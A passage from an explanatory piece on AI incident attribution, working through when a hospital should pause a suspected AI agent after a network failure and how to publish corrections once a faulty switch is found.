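False blame damages the accused company's reputation and can leave the real fault in place. If the hospital removes the agent and stops investigating, a defective switch may bring the network down again.

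Missing a real cause can be more harmful if many organisations use the same agent. Suppose 50 hospitals run it and, if the agent was the cause, each has a 2% chance of a similar failure in the next month. The expected result is one more failure, with a loss of 200 units. Pausing the agent at all 50 hospitals for the month would mean a loss of 50 units, so the threshold for pausing is a 25% probability that the agent was the cause. The hospital's estimate of 9% to 37% spans that threshold, so the most valuable next step is to examine the logs, which could move the whole range above or below 25% within a day. Meanwhile, the probability is already high enough to warn the other hospitals privately.

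Suppose that two weeks later engineers trace the failure to a switch that had been overheating since February. If a complete explanation like this has a likelihood ratio of 1/120, as in the ground stop example, the probability that the agent caused the failure falls to between 0.08% and 0.5%. That is now below the threshold for a pause, so the hospital can reconnect the agent.

The hospital should then publish a correction with the old estimate, the new one and the evidence that changed it. The first statement was not necessarily a mistake, since even its highest figure left a 63% probability that something else was responsible. Deleting the first statement would hide how the estimate changed and make later statements harder to trust. SB 53 also allows developers to amend their reports to regulators, and the European code requires regular updates.

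The hospital should send the correction to everyone who received the first statement, including journalists and the hospitals that got the warning. It should also send the correction directly to the public incident databases, whose original entries might otherwise never change.
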